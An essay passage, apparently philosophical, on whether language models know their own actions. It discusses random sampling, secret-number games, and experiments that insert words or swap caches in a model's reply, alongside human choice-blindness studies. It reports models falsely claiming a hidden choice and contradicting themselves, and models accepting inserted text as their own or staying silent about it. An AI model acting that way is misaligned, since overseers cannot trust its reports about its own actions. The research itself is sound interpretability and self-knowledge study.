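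"What word will you end on?" may be easier to answer than that question about method. But a correct answer wouldn't prove much, because the model could work out a likely rhyme from the first line, as any reader could. In a better test, researchers would insert the feature for "green" at the line break and ask the model, before it writes the line, how the line will end. If it answered "green", and did so only when the inserted feature was going to control the ending, its answer would depend on its plan. This wouldn't settle whether such a plan could also be practical knowledge.

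## Whether random sampling keeps a model from knowing its next action

Even a model that has prepared for the word "rabbit" may fail to write it, because a random draw comes between the network's calculations and every word of its output. This suggests another argument against practical knowledge in language models:

1. A forward pass fixes only the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
2. Sampling picks one token by a random draw outside the network.
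3. Nothing inside the network depends on the result of the draw until the token comes back as input.
4. So a model can't know which token it will write before it has written it.

The argument is sound for tokens whenever more than one token could be sampled. But people don't know their own actions as strings of tokens, and it is much less clear that the argument is sound for an action such as renaming a function.

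### How the draw works

The network first gives every token v in the vocabulary a score, zᵥ. Whoever runs the model chooses a temperature T above zero, and the probability of token v is then

P(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T), with u running over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the renaming agent is about to start a message to the programmer. At T = 1, "Renaming" has a probability of 0.6, "Changing" 0.3 and "Updating" 0.1. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token covers a piece of the line as long as its probability, so at T = 1 a dart that lands at 0.72 picks "Changing", which covers the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9.

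Software often uses an equivalent method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to each score and takes the highest total:

next token = the v with the largest zᵥ / T + Gᵥ, where Gᵥ = −log(−log Uᵥ)

and each Uᵥ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Aboulalaâ proves that each token wins with exactly the probability in the first formula. In the example, the scores could be the logarithms of the three probabilities: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the noise happens to be 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, the totals are −0.31, 0.30 and −1.90, and "Changing" wins.

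The network computes the scores, but the noise is independent of everything it computes. Someone who knew the network's full state could therefore do no better than forecast "Renaming" every time, which would be right 60 per cent of the time. (Guessing at random in the same proportions would be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent of the time.) Forecasting the likeliest word for ten such draws in a row would get all ten right only 0.6 per cent of the time. When models continue their own text, they often give the likeliest word a probability much higher than 60 per cent.

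*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the random draws that select tokens normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Two copies of a model with the same input and seed will write the same text if the computing conditions also match. Anyone with the seed could work out the next token in advance, but the network doesn't have it.

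### A secret number that nobody has chosen

A person can think of a number and keep it to herself. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the same. They told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbers, then had a second model ask it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the first model which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns, even at temperature zero. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's hidden goal was drifting.

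In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that there may have been no hidden goal that could drift. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." His program, not the model, wrote "DONE" into the transcript, but a model that obeyed the instruction would have reached the same state. He then asked which option the model had chosen and compared the answers with those from games in which the transcript already contained a choice.

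| What the transcript contained | Later answers |
|---|---|
| The instruction to choose, and "DONE" | Spread across the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice that sampling had made earlier | The same choice in about 99% of branches |

A separate test asked for the chosen value instead of its number on the list, and both models recovered a choice set beforehand in all 160 cases. The apparent drift almost disappeared when the transcript contained a choice, so the models could keep a secret number once they had one.

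Shkolnikov also gives an argument that doesn't rely on an experiment. Suppose someone plays the same game many times at temperature zero and turns sampling on only for the final answer. Every game is in the same state until then, yet one may end with "3" and another with "7". The difference between those games can't have existed before the answer was sampled. The shared state might lean towards 7, but that leaning is the same in every game, so it isn't a choice of 7 in any particular game.

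He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The name is a little confusing because it sounds like something the model does. People can make the same error about reasons. When Shkolnikov asked why the model had chosen its option, its explanations matched whichever choice sampling had produced, so they couldn't show that the reason had come before the choice.

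*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose two words still fit the public conversation, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But a model that has only the public conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it can't be relying on a fixed secret word. Private notes that carry over between turns remove the problem.

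A model without a secret can, in principle, still give consistent answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, studied a game in which a player guesses a host's five-digit number and the host says how many digits are right. They describe a host that has no number, but answers each guess as if it had just picked one at random from those that fit its earlier answers. Its games have exactly the same probabilities as an honest host's. ChatGPT Voice, however, claimed to have picked a number in all five games and contradicted itself in every one. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place.

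These results don't apply to every current assistant. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that newer Claude models keep their earlier hidden reasoning by default, and that OpenAI lets developers keep it too. A number written in that reasoning can persist from turn to turn without the user seeing it. But if neither the text nor the model's weights determine the number, there is no number until a random draw picks one and it is added to the input.

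### The sceptical case

Some philosophers see a deeper problem with sampling than a lack of foresight. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, not just to those who interpret them, and must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet thinks language models lack both capacities, and that a random draw involves no weighing of reasons and no endorsement of the result, though varied output may look like choice among alternatives. In Keshet's view, even models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the best are still selecting by statistics.

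A random draw doesn't seem able to turn a system into an author. If an atom's decay determined which way a person's arm moved, the decay wouldn't make the movement more her own. But the sampling argument needs to show that a draw stops a system from being an author, and this doesn't show that. Keshet's case would be just as strong against a model that always wrote its likeliest token, so it depends little on sampling. It depends on the claim that models don't respond to reasons, which the paper supports partly by appealing to how they are trained. The paper describes models as learning from human text and sampling only afterwards, which leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled output. Reinforcement learning isn't enough to prove that models respond to reasons, but it makes "statistical regularities in language use" an incomplete account of what shapes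 them.

Keshet is also writing about responsibility rather than self-knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. A sleepwalker might not be responsible for opening a door even if she could say that she was opening it.

### Temperature zero

The simplest reply to the sampling argument is to stop sampling. At T = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so software takes the token with the highest score instead. The forward pass then determines the next token, so a perfect forecast is possible.

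In practice there are exceptions. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server may process one user's request in a group with other people's, and that the group's size can slightly change the order of the arithmetic. Because of rounding, this changes the scores a little. If two tokens are almost tied, their ranking can reverse, and all the text after that point may differ.

A more important difficulty is that a token can be predictable without the model knowing what it will be. With a fixed seed, the next token is as determined at T = 1 as at T = 0, but a network that lacks the seed can't use it to predict the token. At T = 0 the network's own scores are enough to determine the token, but it may not use them to represent what it is about to write. GPT-4o's secret number kept changing at T = 0, so removing the randomness made each change a predictable effect of the new text but didn't give the model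 a settled choice.

### One command in three wordings

A better reply is that an agent can know what it is doing without knowing its next token. It may be unable to predict that it will write the word "Renaming" but still know its action under another description, as renaming `load_config`.

Suppose that each of the three openings leads to a short message and then to a command. If the message begins with "Renaming", the command replaces `load_config` with `read_config` 99 per cent of the time. After "Changing" it does so 98 per cent of the time, and after "Updating" 97 per cent. Before the agent has written anything, the probability that it will issue this command is

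0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.985.

The best forecast of the first word is right 60 per cent of the time, but the forecast "it will issue the renaming command" is right 98.5 per cent of the time. In general, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would carry it out:

P(action) = Σ P(text), over every text that the harness would turn into that action.

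Hydari and Iqbal similarly distinguish variation in wording from variation in what an agent does, but they also show how easily a small difference in wording can change the action. In their example, a customer-support agent gives the command `lookup_order` a probability of 0.64 and `escalate_case` 0.20, so the random draw determines whether the agent checks an order or passes the complaint to a person. A database query for active customers differs by only a few tokens from one that also includes pending customers.

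Whether sampling hides an action depends on how the probability is spread. If nearly every likely text leads to the same action, sampling can't hide it. But the sum above is a fact about the model that an outsider could estimate by running it many times. The network calculates probabilities only for the next token, and it need not represent the 98.5 per cent anywhere. The rhyme experiments offer some evidence that a model can represent where its text is heading, because in some models a representation of the final word shaped the line even though sampling could vary the words in between.

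### Shaky hands and identical packets

Human action is also partly random. Nobody can sign her name exactly the same way twice, and a darts player who aims at the bullseye doesn't know which millimetre of the board she will hit, though she still knows that she is throwing at the bullseye. If unpredictable details don't deprive people of practical knowledge, it is hard to see why unpredictable wording should deprive a model of it.

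The comparison works well for the choice between "Renaming" and "Changing", but less well when the random draw affects something that matters. Shkolnikov gave his two models an equipment log and asked questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. In most cases the sampling settings excluded the false answer. Where they left it possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, and sampling sometimes produced a false answer when the model had given the true one a higher probability. A person whose tongue slipped that often between "yes" and "no" could hardly claim to know what she was about to say. We could call the model's false answers mistakes in performance, like pressing the wrong button, only if giving "yes" a higher probability amounts to meaning "yes", and that probability may be only an expectation about text.

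People also pick arbitrarily. A shopper who wants butter may have no reason to prefer either of two identical packets. She can't say which she will take until she reaches for one. But she knows that she is buying butter, and once her hand is moving she knows that she is taking the packet on the left. Not knowing in advance which packet she would take doesn't make her a mere observer of her own action.

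If an action is a single token, the model can't know the result of the draw while still acting, because the draw also completes the action. With a longer action, it could. When the support agent draws the first token that distinguishes `escalate_case` from `lookup_order`, most of the command is still to come. The network writes the rest with the choice already in its input, just as Shkolnikov's models stuck to the number that sampling had picked for them. The sampling argument can't settle one remaining difference from the shopper's case. The network gets the result of the draw from a token, but the shopper doesn't seem to find out which packet she is taking by noticing where her hand has gone.

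### Making the draw first

Suppose the computer throws the dart before the forward pass and puts the result, 0.72, into the model's input. A network that can work out where the pieces of the line begin and end can now tell that it will write "Changing". The sampling is as random as before, but it no longer keeps the network from knowing its next token. Over many runs, the words come out in the same proportions, so a user wouldn't notice any difference.

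Draxler, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*, built a system like this to generate text faster. They make the random draws for several future tokens and give them all to the network at once. Given the text so far, the first draw determines the first new token, so the network can use that draw in place of the token when it predicts the second, and so on. In one version, the network gets the earlier draws but not the one for the token it is predicting. Draxler and colleagues prove that its best prediction is then the ordinary probabilities, which in the renaming example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it also gets the missing draw, its best prediction is a single token. Real networks make errors, so an ordinary model checks the predictions. Each round of checking yielded 4.2 tokens on average, and generation was 2.4 times as fast.

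*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes a more recent design that turns a list of random numbers into a whole text in one call. The sampling argument doesn't apply to such a model, because nothing is sampled after the forward pass. A random input could also give a model a secret number without anyone writing it down, since games with different inputs would no longer be in the same state. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) suggests that a model given its randomness at the start may be able to co-ordinate several random decisions in advance.

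But knowing what is coming isn't always practical knowledge. If the network reads 0.72 and predicts what a separate sampler will do with it, the network is relying on evidence, and a false number would lead it to a false prediction. On the definition built from Anscombe's remarks, it knows its next word by observation, as a prisoner might learn from a timetable where the guards will take him.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a network could instead do the sampling itself if it received the random noise as input and could pick out the highest total. The random number would then help decide the word, rather than being evidence about a decision made outside the network. If someone changed 0.72 to 0.40, the network would write "Renaming", and a forecast of "Renaming" would be right. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants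 is in a similar position. She has to look at the coin to decide where to go, but once she has set off, she doesn't need it to know where she is going. The two designs involve the same amount of randomness but differ in whether the random number feeds a forecast or a decision.

### Which descriptions sampling hides

Random sampling keeps an ordinary model from knowing whether a description of its next action will be true to the extent that the description is true on some possible draws and false on others. If the description has probability p given everything in the network's input, a forecast of whether it will be true can't be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. The model usually can't predict its exact wording with certainty. It also can't predict with certainty any choice that the input and the weights leave open, such as which of ten equally good numbers to name, or whether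 to look up an order or escalate a complaint when both are likely.

Random sampling does little to keep a model from knowing what nearly all its likely texts have in common. Before the renaming agent writes anything, those texts may all have it working on the programmer's request and issuing a command to rename `load_config`. They may differ on whether it first searches for other uses of the name. If so, sampling keeps the agent from knowing whether it will search until it draws the token that starts the search, when it has hardly begun.

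The model can't know whether other descriptions of its next action will be true, for reasons unrelated to random sampling. An agent that doesn't know whether the disk is write-protected can't be sure it will succeed in renaming anything, and it would be just as uncertain at temperature zero.

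## Whether models can tell their own words from words put in their mouths

If a model learns what it has done only by reading, and relies on the role label to tell whose words it is reading, it can be expected to accept any text placed in its turn as its own. For example, if someone replaced the renaming agent's command with one that deletes `load_config` and then asked about it, the agent would probably say that it meant to write that command.

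Some models seem to judge a message to be their own based on little more than its being in their turn. Li and colleagues placed the same message in different turns and asked Qwen3.8-27B who had written it. The model gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was in its own turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. They then edited a few directions in each layer's activations, so that a message in the model's turn carried the internal mark of a user's message. The claim of authorship almost disappeared in all six models they edited. The opposite edit made the models more likely to claim a user's message as their own.

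But models also reject words in their own turn, sometimes with an apology. They must therefore be using something besides the label, though that could also be in the text.

### Style, recomputation and stored intentions

The renaming agent could object to the substituted command on three grounds. It might notice that the command isn't in its usual style. It might reread the programmer's request, work out what it would have written, and find that the substituted command doesn't match. Or it might find that the command conflicts with an intention the network stored before the command appeared.

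Judging by style is a skilled form of reading, and an outsider who knew the model's habits could do it too. Recomputing draws on the model's own dispositions, but it resembles how a person might decide whether she wrote an unsigned note, by asking what she would have written. Neither requires a trace, such as a stored intention, of what the network was doing when it was about to write the command.

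Many tests of self-recognition show the model a text in a fresh conversation, where it has no stored intention to recall. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", since the model can use only statistical regularities in the text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, gave Llama-3.1-70B one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and summaries by people with a probability near zero. But its answers seemed to depend more on whether it could have written a summary than on whether it had. It was about as likely to claim summaries from a base model, which has had no post-training, as its own. It also claimed most of what it had written when told to be a librarian (0.89) but hardly anything it had written as a pirate (0.05).

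To find out whether models use stored intentions, researchers have to stay within one conversation and change the stored state without changing the words.

### A random word in the reply

Lindsey tested this with Claude models. The model saw a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The model usually called it an accident.

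Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection, adding the pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the forced reply. He got this pattern by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. At that moment the model is about to talk about bread, so the pattern may resemble an intention to do so. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

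He ran the test on 50 random pairs, each a sentence and a forced word, and had another model judge whether each answer disowned the word.

| Concept injected | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually disowned the word |
| The forced word | Before the reply | It disowned the word less often |
| A random other word | Before the reply | No comparable drop |
| The forced word | After the reply, during the question | No comparable drop |

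The random-word control rules out the explanation that any disturbance makes the model more agreeable. The injection during the question rules out another, that "bread" just seems more acceptable while its pattern is active. The effect depends on when the injection happens, as it should if the model checks the word against an earlier state.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed it to a lesser degree. In Opus 4.1 it peaked with injection at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. Injection about two thirds of the way through, which had worked best when the model had to report an injected concept, did not produce the effect. So the model probably uses different mechanisms to check an output against an earlier state and to report that state.

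This is direct evidence against the claim that models only read back their own output, because the same words led to different answers, as they did in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' cache experiment.

The result is weaker evidence that the model consulted an intention. Lindsey treats recomputing from the raw text and consulting a stored intention as the ends of a spectrum, and the result is consistent with several points on it. The injection may have planted something like a plan to say "bread". Or it may have changed the network's representation of the sentence so that "bread" became a natural association, in which case a model that recomputed what it would have said would also accept the word. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it could still have changed what the model associated with the sentence.

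Lindsey suggests that the mechanism is a consistency check, in which attention compares the word in the reply with what the network had predicted at earlier positions. Such a check needn't represent the earlier state as an intention. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be accurate without monitoring the state as such. The check can also give the wrong answer, as when Opus 4.1 said that it had meant "bread" although Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

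Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment and compared the models at whichever layer and strength worked best for each.

### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition that don't depend on asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

H = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v),

which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. When the renaming agent gives "Renaming", "Changing" and "Updating" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 (in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms). If it were 98 per cent sure of one word and gave another the remaining 2 per cent, the entropy would be 0.10.

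Overall, they report entropy three to four times lower on text the model itself generated (on-policy text) than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so the more telling comparison used five models' answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing more predictable prose than the rest could not alone produce this pattern.

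The effect grew with model size. Models with about two billion parameters showed almost none, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on the others'.

The effect also depended on post-training. G. and Lindsey tested successive versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, each on its own text. The base model showed almost no effect. After training on example replies, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of replies extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it further. The effect's early appearance is surprising because neither of the first two methods requires the model to learn from text it has just produced. G. and Lindsey think that post-training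 may make the model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

Part of the explanation is how the network responds to surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log P(token), or 0.51 for "Renaming" and 1.20 for "Changing" in the example above. If H is the entropy before a token arrives and H′ the entropy after it, G. and Lindsey found that roughly

(H′ − H) / H = a (S − H) / H + β.

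The network becomes less certain about what comes next after a token more surprising than expected, and more certain after a less surprising one. The strength of this effect, a, was similar in a base model and a post-trained one. The offset, β, was near zero outside the chat format but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where even a token exactly as surprising as expected left the model more certain. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, entropy rose, so the network seems to use this pattern.

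"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. A model's own text consists largely of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and such tokens make it more confident. The transcript argument is compatible with this effect, since the model could show it just by reading text that happens to be probable under its own distribution. The result does show that a post-trained model processes some text in its turn differently from other text, even when nothing prompts it to comment on the difference.

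### Committing to a topic

G. and Lindsey also found signs of an intention that forms before the reply begins. They used eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. Llama's base model wrote about many foods, sports and philosophers. The post-trained model often repeated the same few, and for all eight prompts its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies than the base model's did.

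They describe this as committing to a topic before the first token. That is right when one topic has nearly all the probability, because the input and the weights then determine the topic. When several topics remain likely, Shkolnikov's point about secret numbers applies, and no topic is chosen until sampling.

In a further test, the researchers prefilled the reply with a few words such as "Haggis is", which the model had produced when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the reply had higher entropy when these words followed "Think of a food" than when they followed "Describe haggis". The same happened in all eight domains, but the pattern reversed in the base model. So the post-trained model became less certain when the opening departed from what it was likely to say, even though the words were in its own style. Style alone can't explain this, so the model must be sensitive to how well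 the words fit the prompt, though it could be recomputing that fit as it reads.

### Changing the cache behind a finished answer

In their last experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B for an explicit verdict. They told it that there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and end by stating whether there had been a prefill. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the positions of the user's question with those from a related question. They did this in two directions:

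- The model answered "Think of a food" freely and would normally have reported no prefill. The researchers swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis". With the swap at a suitable moment, the model disowned its own answer in all eight domains.
- The researchers prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", and the model would normally have detected this. They again swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", and the model accepted the inserted opening.

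They measured the second effect in the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began examining the answer. The model therefore reaches its verdict by comparing the answer with whatever the cache holds at the question's positions at that point, not by relying on a warning sign it recorded while writing.

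G. and Lindsey take the cache at those positions to store the model's intent. A less interesting possibility is that replacing the cached keys and values also replaces the question, since later positions have no other access to it. If the question is now "Describe haggis", an answer about pizza gives good reason to suspect tampering, while an answer about haggis gives none. A careful reader who had never formed an intention would reach the same verdicts. The experiment refutes the idea that the model judges by its role label or by the style of the answer alone, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a stored intention or rereads the question.

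A better design keeps the words of the question fixed as well. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge* for a related problem, whether a model can say where its answer came from. Four open models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then said whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. A model might answer "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital of France, or after reading an unrelated sentence about snow melting on the hills. When the researchers replaced or removed the document after the answer, the reports never changed, although the models could quote the new document. The researchers then swapped the cached question and answer between runs where both were worded identically. After the swap, the report always matched the run that the cache came from.

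The reports therefore depended on a trace of earlier processing rather than a fresh look at the document. Afendulev and colleagues counted only runs in which the model had answered and reported as expected before the swap. They also can't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant one was available. Their experiment concerns where an answer came from, not who wrote it. Still, it is clearer evidence than the haggis experiment that a model can answer a question about its own earlier output from a stored state that can't be inferred from the wording.

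If a model consults stored intentions, it may well consult another model's, because stored states don't reliably show whose they are. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, gave two copies of a model different private priorities and let one, the receiver, use the other's cache alongside its own. When the borrowed cache occupied the same positions as the receiver's own context, the receiver gave its partner's priority as its own in about half its answers, even though the text the cache was computed from named the owner. Placing the borrowed cache before the receiver's context reduced this to 5 per cent in Qwen3-4B, but only to 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

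### Why becoming less certain isn't the same as detecting a prefill

G. and Lindsey tested whether a model detects a prefill from its own raised uncertainty. They split the effect of the cache swap into the part along the directions in which the network represents entropy and surprise, and everything else. Adding only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap.

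So Llama becomes less certain after surprising words through one mechanism and reports a prefill through another. The first operates at every token and affects the next prediction, even when nobody asks who wrote the text. The second compares the answer with the question, and the model uses it only when it has to judge whether the answer was prefilled. A model may therefore respond differently to inserted words and still fail to report them.

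But explicit recognition can also depend heavily on entropy, so the division can't simply be between implicit and explicit recognition. In the test with news summaries, G. pushed the same model's activations along a direction related to entropy. Pushing one way made the model claim nearly every summary as its own, and pushing the other way made it disown nearly every one, regardless of who had written them. Perhaps the difference is that the model can compare a prefill with a question, but has little to judge an isolated summary by except how the text reads.

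### Whether probability explains it all

The simplest rival explanation, that a model claims whatever text it finds probable, has considerable support. Across 22 characters that G. asked Llama to play, the model was less likely to claim a character's summaries the more uncertain it was when reading them as itself, relative to reading them in character (a correlation of −0.81).

Memorized text is the main counterexample. Llama finds passages from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence highly predictable but doesn't claim to have written them. A more refined version of the explanation compares two probabilities:

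log P(text | I wrote it) − log P(text | someone else wrote it).

A famous passage is likely whether the model or someone else wrote it, so its predictability is not evidence that the model did. G. found some support for this kind of comparison when the model played distinctive characters such as a pirate. The model's claims to have written a text then depended on how much less uncertain it was about the text when in character than when acting as the ordinary assistant. But when the model judged texts as the ordinary assistant, neither the base model nor any character served as a similar point of comparison, so the idea remains speculative in the case that matters most here.

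Probability and intention also aren't really competing explanations in Lindsey's experiment. The forced word "bread" was improbable given the text, and the injection presumably made it more probable given the network's state, so checking the word against that state is a way of checking its probability. The transcript argument depends on whether the model estimates this probability from the text alone or uses what it computed before the word appeared. Lindsey's control with the later injection favours the latter.

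### Newer models and agent transcripts

G. and Lindsey tested models well behind the frontier on simple prompts. They did not test agent tasks, in which a model's own words alternate with file contents and tool outputs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and used some agent transcripts.

Their main test used harmless preferences, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text into its turn that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned a reply it had written. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning.

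Models also often returned to their usual preference without saying that anything was wrong. Opus 4.5 might continue a paragraph praising blockbusters and then conclude in favour of indie games. Across the models, this tendency barely correlated with detecting the insertion. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to disown it but hardly changed how often they returned to their own preference. Whether the text opposed that preference had a large effect on how often they returned to it and a smaller effect on how often they disowned the text. Style therefore seems to be a major reason models disown text, whereas a model can resist an inserted opinion just by having a stable opinion of its own.

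In agent transcripts, models' judgments about whether they had written the text were erratic. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding work from other models' but close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who had written the messages. Opus 4.5 was therefore judging authorship by reading the transcript, and was relying on the wrong evidence.

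Models also rarely mention replaced text unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. An odd word in a model's turn also doesn't necessarily lead it to report interference with its internal states. When Lederman and Mahowald changed the models' opening word, the models still reported no injections in trials where there were none.

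If someone swapped the renaming agent's command for one that deletes `load_config`, the agent might well restore the function, because the programmer had asked it to rename the function, not delete it. It could do this without ever indicating that the command wasn't its own.

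## How people come to own actions and choices that were not theirs

Since 2005, psychologists have been secretly swapping people's actions and choices for different ones, and people object much less often than one would think. The renaming agent did not object when its command was swapped, whereas we would expect a human programmer to. The transcript argument relies on this contrast, which is weaker than it looked if people also find out what they did from what they see and hear.

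### The wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. For three pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with hidden cards so that the person picked up the photograph they had not chosen. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

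People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. How alike the two faces were made no difference. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

People explained choices they hadn't made in much the same way as their real ones. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. But others described their original choice, like the man who held a picture of a solemn woman and said he had chosen her because she smiled. So people who don't report the swap can still retain a trace of their real choice. Similarly, models often return to their usual preference without mentioning the text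 someone has inserted.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarizes later studies that found the effect with moral and political opinions as well as faces. Experimenters reversed people's answers to questions on these topics. People noticed a third to a half of the reversals as they happened, and some defended the opposite of what they had said. Reversing political answers also shifted how people intended to vote. In Wu's own study, 50 online workers repeatedly chose the better of two chatbot replies. On four trials per worker, the next page showed the other reply as their choice. The workers did not object to 91 per cent of these swaps.

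Some of these people may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In Wu's study, nine people never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size which suggests that some people detect swaps covertly. But The Psychologist reported that Johansson's later interviews had convinced him that people weren't just afraid to speak up. People's later choices are better evidence. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that people come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose, and that this preference can last at least a week, which politeness wouldn't explain. The 13 per cent figure probably understates how much people notice, but many of them do seem to accept the choice as theirs.

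### Invented reasons

Psychologists had doubted people's explanations of their own choices long before this. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned its position. They talked about differences in quality that didn't exist. The result shows that the shoppers as a group explained their choices wrongly, but it doesn't show which shopper was wrong about what. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue that research. By swapping the photograph a particular person chose for another, experimenters can show that a reason she gives can't have been hers.

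Invented reasons seem to be a problem for Anscombe, who says intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Newstead even identifies practical knowledge with knowledge of one's reasons. If people explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, they may be inventing their explanations in both cases. Johansson and colleagues mention this radical reading but don't endorse it.

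The natural reply is that the swaps affect people's answers about why they prefer a face, not about why they are pointing at it. Someone in the face experiment points in order to show the experimenter which face she prefers, and the card trick doesn't cast doubt on that reason. "Because of her dark hair" explains why she prefers the face, and a preference isn't something she does in order to achieve anything. Similarly, a shopper who has no idea that position influenced her choice of stockings can still know that she is picking out a pair because someone asked her to.

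This reply works less well for politics, where a person's opinion about a policy may be her reason for voting as she does. If an experimenter reverses her written answer and she defends the reversed version, she is wrong about what she thought an hour ago. But the swap can change what people think, so she may still be right about why she now intends to vote as she does.

Invented reasons don't show that real reasons are never available. The models Shkolnikov tested explained whichever choice sampling had produced, but when he put both a choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, they gave that reason.

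### Matching a movement against its prediction

Choice blindness concerns what a person chose a moment ago, whereas Anscombe's claim is about what a person is doing now. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people recognize their present actions as their own.

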